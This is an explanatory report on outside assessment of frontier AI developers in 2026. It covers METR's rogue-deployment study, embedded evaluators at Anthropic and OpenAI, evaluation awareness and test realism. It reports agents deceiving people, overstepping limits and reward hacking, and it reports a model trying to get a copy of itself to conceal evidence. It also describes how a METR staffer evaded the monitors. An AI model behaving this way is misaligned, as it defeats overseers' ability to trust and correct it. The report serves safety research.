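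METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as success was easy to check. In one benchmark, agents rebuilt complex programs without seeing the original code. METR also set open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need in order to last.

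To assess motive, METR collected incidents in which agents had misbehaved. It rated each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary, reports 44 incidents. According to another summary, BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, 25 of them involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a careful human reviewer. METR also found cheating in 16% of the apparently successful runs on its hard tasks.

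The 44 incidents can't give a rate, because they came from public documents, the companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests, and nobody counted the uneventful runs alongside them. The 16% rate applies only to METR's tasks, and staff may give agents quite different work. Together, the figures support METR's conclusion that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken drastic action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The evidence of motive is therefore stronger for a small rogue deployment that helps an agent finish a task than for a lasting attempt to escape control.

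On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but had gaps. The METR employee at Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. However, METR judged that the monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also read the employee's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models of early 2026 had to do their hardest thinking in text that monitors could read, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to get past the monitors.

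That reassurance may not last. By September, Charnock and colleagues had cited findings from OpenAI and AISI that OpenAI's Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. It was also better at controlling what it wrote when it did reason in text.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. "Plausibly" is a judgement about what could have happened, and METR did not give a probability for it.

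METR describes the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The report gives a useful picture of the industry in early 2026, but readers can't use it to tell which of the four companies was safest.

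### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR addressed the narrower question of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's development of more capable AI. The answer matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and fix any problems found.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI by staff. They also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic supplied free model use, which METR used mostly to analyse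 the data.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only part of the uncertainty, since other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

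The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too large and weaken the headline figure. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

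METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, Lorica reports. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. The 80% figure is much less certain than the benchmark trend, because METR based it on judgement and could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that used no AI.

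METR says Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR saw from the public version, including most of what METR found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, even with the redacted material. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is broader than what METR measured, because most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

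The number matters because a factor of two is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company says it will have reached "dramatically accelerated" progress when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this line. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project or see the redacted evidence. Her reading is reasonable for METR's central estimate, but a true figure of 1.4 would fall well short. (METR also judged, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July.)

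Cotra also points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That it will compound is a big assumption. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but it measured about one year of faster progress at one company, which is very little to extrapolate from.

### Who works inside Anthropic and OpenAI now

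Both companies have since brought in more outsiders, on quite different terms. The table compares the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Assessor | Company | Staff and length | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards |
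| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training |

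Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

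Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture, a large consulting firm, as evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads Accenture's part of the work. Anthropic is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend $1 billion on building capacity for this kind of evaluation generally, so the figure gives little indication of how many people will work at Anthropic. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but it was still working out many of the details.

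OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of four organisations a separate question. Apollo Research's is the most ambitious, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides it into four parts: whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke them into doing so, whether they do so during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo's six staff work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

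METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success.) OpenAI chose the run, but METR can sample checkpoints and records from it and decide what to look for. The two have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce will study the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought. The staff will also see many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce. The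 two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire is different, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It studies what happens inside a model during training and helps the company find faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire could still make the models safer, and it plans to publish some of what it learns, but it probably won't give the public a judgment of OpenAI.

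### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Several researchers say the November programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

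Von Arx's objection is practical, because employees can tell assessors about things the assessors didn't ask about. An engineer who thinks a test is misleading may also be reluctant to say so once the company joins the conversation.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they have a way to get formal statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its important safety claims.

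The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce, one of OpenAI's chosen partners, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Standards are lacking, as Anthropic also acknowledged when it announced its work with Accenture, but OpenAI could still have given assessors the access Altman described. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. But he was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners and useful questions without being forced to.

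Transluce can probably judge a set of alignment tests without reading Slack messages, and Apollo will have enough people to examine its four questions in some depth. Limited access is most harmful when the important problem lies outside the questions assessors agreed to examine, which may well happen at a company whose models have already behaved in ways it didn't expect.

### Judging the arrangements

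Charnock and colleagues offer a more systematic way to compare the programmes, published before Anthropic announced METR's new access or OpenAI announced any of its four pilots. They set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before an assessment: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, on what terms, what to publish, and whom to tell about serious concerns.

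For the first, they recommend at least three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's four pilots cover alignment from several angles and monitoring to some extent. None of them is mainly about security controls, which is surprising because OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face by getting past such controls. METR's role at Anthropic is broad enough to include all three subjects, but six people may not have time for each.

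The authors want assessors to have the same access to information as employees who do similar work, and they want developers to explain any refusal. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to this. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models during its study of research speed, but it did most of that work before the October announcement. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders should at least learn where the limits were.

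The difference is clearest in duration. Charnock and colleagues argue for continuous assessment, because companies keep changing their models and monitors and findings can soon be out of date. METR's presence at Anthropic is ongoing, while Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms of four months and six weeks respectively. Charnock and colleagues accept repeated shorter reviews as a stopgap, with extra investigations after serious incidents, and OpenAI's plans for 2027 could develop into something similar. They also list unannounced visits as an option, which would give a company less time to tidy up before assessors arrive.

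The fifth question, about terms, includes which assessors the company admits. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, which gives it some say over who inspects it. States have a similar power under nuclear safeguards, where they must consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends. The arrangement is defensible as long as OpenAI uses it to screen for security problems and conflicts of interest, as the agreement describes, and does not reject people for being critical.

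Transluce's terms give it good ways to escalate problems. If its staff have a dispute with OpenAI about access, they can take it to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Charnock and colleagues recommend something close to this for now, but eventually want a further route to a government body for serious problems that a company leaves unresolved.

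They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, which current assessors would find hard to sustain at several companies at once. Each person an assessor places inside a developer is one fewer for pre-release tests and research. METR already has staff at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI.

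## Do test results show how a system behaves in real use?

An outside test is evidence about real use only if the prompts, the system and the system's behaviour are all close to those found when nobody is testing. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers keep users' conversations private. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which can compare a model's test results with the same model's later behaviour with users.

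### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. Once the next model was released, the grader checked its real conversations the same way. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it mostly concerns ordinary chat.

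Hard prompts can expose a weakness, but in this comparison they gave almost no indication of whether users would see more or less of a problem. OpenAI's system cards report how each model handles "challenging prompts", which are real messages that OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded to them badly. When a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The replays predicted it 92% of the time.

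The replays were less accurate at predicting exact rates. Their estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates and correlated strongly with them (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but a high correlation is easier to get when some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model worked about as well overall. The replays were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

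Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with data that any outsider can get. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. They had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the failure rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is surprisingly good, given that the conversations are old and 3% of them are only a greeting.

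The public data worked much worse for the six categories of failure connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, though raw ratios like this can be huge when a failure is very rare. Few people in 2023 asked chatbots to do long tasks with tools, so the old conversations contain few opportunities for such failures.

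Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four developers. Their ranking was almost identical, for the 11 models covered by both, to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. They suggest that both methods may measure general quality, since a sloppy model does badly on almost any test. Agreement between the two tests also doesn't show that either matches real use. Only the comparison with OpenAI's logs can show that, and OpenAI's own staff carried out both studies, so no outsider has checked the real rates.

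### Differences between the tested system and the one in use

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic in its web browser but acts as if it had searched for something. The replays gave a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. They concluded that most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product, without which the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For the worst errors, mismatched tools and software around the model therefore mattered more than slightly outdated prompts.

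Agents make this harder because their actions depend on files and services that change constantly. The same team simulated the tools of OpenAI's coding agent and asked another model to identify the real run in each pair of real and simulated runs. At first, the model mistook the simulation for the real run 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the error rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An outside assessor would seldom have any of that material.

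The tested model may differ from the released one. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 concerned an early checkpoint, and AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A similar problem arises in consumer audits when researchers test through the API but the public uses the app.

Even if a test uses the right version of a system, that version can change afterward. For the typical category in OpenAI's data, the failure rate varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. During those months, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and made other adjustments, and users' requests may also have shifted. The data can't separate these causes, but they suggest that a test from launch week may be a poor guide to the same product three months later.

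Test results can also mislead when assessors don't try hard enough to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) stresses the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retries that let a model work through a long task. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness summarised earlier work so that the model kept track of it. On AISI's cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested.

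A score from a weak harness is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Treating it as the model's full ability is dangerous in a safety test, since an attacker with more money or patience may get much further than the assessor did. OpenAI asks people testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because that is how customers are likely to use them. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different developers' systems, which is harder to accept because OpenAI's models would presumably have an advantage.

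### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Test results understate a model's capability when the harness is weak and overstate it when the model cheats. Assessors can sometimes correct for cheating. METR initially estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers ruled out successes that came from reward hacking.

In June 2026, METR could not correct its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often that every way of scoring the cheating attempts had a serious problem. METR had run the model on its usual software tasks with ReAct, a simple harness in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR counted as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy the task disallowed.

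| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | No data remained for several informative long tasks |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Sol gets credit for work it didn't do, and the tasks can't measure horizons this long |

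The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, a few disputed runs can change the estimate a lot.

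Even the cheating rate may partly depend on the test. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Another assessor who gave Sol similar tasks with stricter instructions could get a different time horizon.

METR still learned something about real use, because OpenAI had shared incidents from its internal use of the model. Across these incidents and its own tests, METR saw both cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour. In one incident, Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch more serious problems too. This is only moderately convincing, since a model that hid its actions more carefully would leave fewer traces.

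Every model that UK AISI has checked for cheating has cheated. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a monitoring model to check each run of its hacking tasks for actions outside the rules. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so training methods probably matter more than ability. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning either.

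UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its published figures. It can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed. The reviews also take time, which testers rarely have before a launch.

### Can models recognise a test?

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. It scored each model by AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

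These scores depend on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that all the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. Among real-use transcripts, the model that had written the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, although it should have explained none. Questions that revealed one model's awareness could also make another look almost unaware. A low score may therefore reflect poorly chosen questions rather than a lack of awareness.

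When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from OpenAI's traditional tests as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, which is probably the replay method's greatest advantage.

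A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, reports AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. An assessor who counted only these disclosures would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

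Developers count how often a model mentions being in a test because such mentions are easy to count. Reflection AI reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that, apart from jailbreak tests, its Beam model mentioned being in a test about as often during safety tests as on ordinary prompts. The company acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Assessors with white-box access can examine the model's internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in each of six models. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it.

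### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Some of the best evidence that suspecting a test can change a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers looked for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to an idea) that had grown stronger during alignment training. Many concerned fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed the feature for such content, the model talked about tests much less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on suspecting a test, although suppressing a feature can have other side effects.

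Results from open-weight models are more mixed. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13% when models were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12% when they were told that the situation was real. These averages only weakly support the paper's argument that benchmarks overstate safety because models behave better in tests, since the models were just as careful when told the situation was real. However, models may behave differently in actual use than when they are simply told a situation is real.

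A model's behavior also depends on what kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, as it answered risky requests. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A single awareness score would not show this difference. In an experiment on eight open-weight models, inserting a remark about being tested into their partly finished reasoning barely changed their answers, perhaps because the models had already settled on them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a model's awareness of being tested had effects that differed in size, and even direction, between models.

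Frontier models are difficult to assess in practice because their awareness of being tested and their good behaviour have been rising together. AISI's results from November lend some support to METR's worry that better-behaved models may only have learned to evade detection. After a July accident in its cyber tests, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether models would act against people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 took the most serious prohibited step in 60% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

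Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the newer models' improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic may have made its models much safer between these releases, but this test can't confirm it.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra took the prohibited step in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought the consequences were real. AISI still advises assessors to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence. In the July accident, Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated, so a model that believes it is in a test could still harm real people.

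A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, and Apollo Research has run into this problem with at least two models. To see whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose, Apollo gave it reason to think that high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two versions of the test, but 52% of its reasoning samples contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. The result is reassuring only if GPT-5.5 would have done the same without that suspicion. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

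Several groups are trying to make tests more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated event so that a simulator could make it more lifelike. They also placed the tested model in a realistic coding harness. Combining the two methods improved realism more than using either alone. But some tests may always look suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which compared test tasks with AISI staff's real use of a coding agent, notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. If a model has this information, the task itself can be evidence of a test, however lifelike the details.

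### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose that a test is realistic and the model passes every trial. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

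The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

The bound is a worst case. A model that passes 1,000 trials may never fail, or it may fail up to 3 million times in a billion uses, and the test can't show which. Sheahan and Carroll used the same calculation for their 100,000 WildChat conversations, in which a failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

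The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but often they aren't. An assessor might write 20 versions of each of 50 scenarios, making 1,000 prompts. If all the versions of a scenario always pass or fail together, the test has only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Poor grading also weakens the result. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles.

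The trials must also represent real use, which is harder to achieve. A thousand exam-style questions answered without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only for questions of that kind. If the model detected the test and behaved better because of it, the results put no limit on how often it fails with users.

Ordinary testing cannot reliably detect or rule out very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. Replaying a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and an assessor would need about 30 million trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 10 million. They suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. This could greatly reduce the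 testing needed, but it works only if researchers can guess which conversations are risky. It would also miss failures that depend on a new tool absent from the old conversations.

### How much assessors can claim

In May, OpenAI advised assessors to match each test to a specific claim. To show what a model can do, they should use the strongest harness a capable user could plausibly build. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, they should attack it as hard as the attackers it is supposed to stop would. OpenAI wants reports to describe these choices and explain how the assessors checked for cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance, broken tasks, and answers the model had already seen in training.

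This is good advice for tests of ability and safeguards, and METR already follows much of it in its report on Sol. But OpenAI says it does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, the kind of testing that evaluation awareness undermines most. Readers can learn from better reporting that a model suspected it was being tested, but not what it would have done otherwise.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies' safety claims about the risk that people lose control of AI. She considers the science too immature to check such claims cleanly. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to do well on the benchmarks and little else.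 The companies' claims are also often too vague to prove or disprove.

Cotra still sees value in auditing, but thinks outsiders should first produce much more evidence. She wants them to investigate like scientists, by forming hypotheses about risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing enough of the evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions. She works at METR, which does this kind of investigation, but METR's experience with Sol supports her case. An assessor asked only to verify a time horizon would have had no robust number to verify, while the transcripts of the cheating were informative.

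Her argument is much weaker for narrower claims. OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5.4 would commit calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies was precise enough for the real figures to prove it wrong, though only someone with access to the company's logs could have checked.

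## How much access do assessors need, and what can go wrong?

Showing that a model behaves well takes more access than showing that it misbehaves. One proven lie refutes the claim "this model does not deceive its developer", and an assessor might catch that lie with only a chat window. Confirming the claim is much harder, and each deeper level of access lets an assessor rule out only some of the ways it could be false.

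With black-box access, an assessor can set tasks that give the model a reason to lie, such as reporting on work it failed to finish, and compare its report with what happened. The model's raw chain of thought, if the developer shares it, may reveal a plan to mislead. If the assessor finds no lies, they can put an upper limit on how often the model lies in situations like those tested. But they can't rule out a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because nobody can try every input.

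Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of falsely answering "yes" when its developer asks whether it ran a safety check. An assessor who asks 100 times still has a 37% chance of getting only honest answers, but one with log-probabilities can read the 1% directly. This works best for short answers, since a longer lie can be worded in many ways. Assessors may also be able to train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities or behaviours that ordinary questions miss.

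With white-box access, assessors can read and change the model's internal activity. They could train a classifier on this activity in cases where the model is known to be lying, then use it to check the model's reports to its developer. They could also suppress the activity linked to recognising a test, and see whether the model stays honest. Apollo Research (2026) argues that assessors need this depth of access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless until its release. But a classifier may miss kinds of lying that were absent from its training examples, so even white-box access can't prove that a model is honest.

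Assessors also need incident records, transcripts of internal use and conversations with employees, because access to the model doesn't show whether it has already deceived the developer's staff.

### Three access levels for the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each adding to the one before. This paper is separate from the one on embedded assessments, which has the same lead author.

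| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, chain of thought and versions without safeguards | Outline of the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, how well safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: log-probabilities, further training, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
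| AL3 | White-box: full access to internal activity and to the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on what staff can access | More than 20 business days | Models with a step-change in capability, or when the release decision depends on the result |

The Code recognises three standards of appropriate access, which it calls best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to these in order. On their reading, AL1 is the legal minimum for companies that sign, though they acknowledge that others could interpret the Code differently.

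Some tests have been too short to meet AL1. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra access of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another. Log-probabilities let assessors reach a firm result from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But some gaps can't be filled this way. A backdoor is very hard to find through black-box testing, even for an assessor who has the whole training dataset.

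Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach, and they have a good case, since developers have already offered most of its elements to one outside party or another. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, gave the British and American government institutes details of how their safeguards worked. White-box access was much rarer. When the paper came out in January 2026, its authors knew of no outside assessor that had tried it on a closed model. Goodfire's researchers now study the internals of OpenAI's models, but mainly for OpenAI's benefit.

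### Four assurance levels for whole companies

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels, a scale of confidence in audits. The relevant deception in this scale is deception by the company, because an auditor may have to rely on documents and statements that the company supplies.

| Level | Length | What auditors work from | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
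| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks | API access, some internal information and the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
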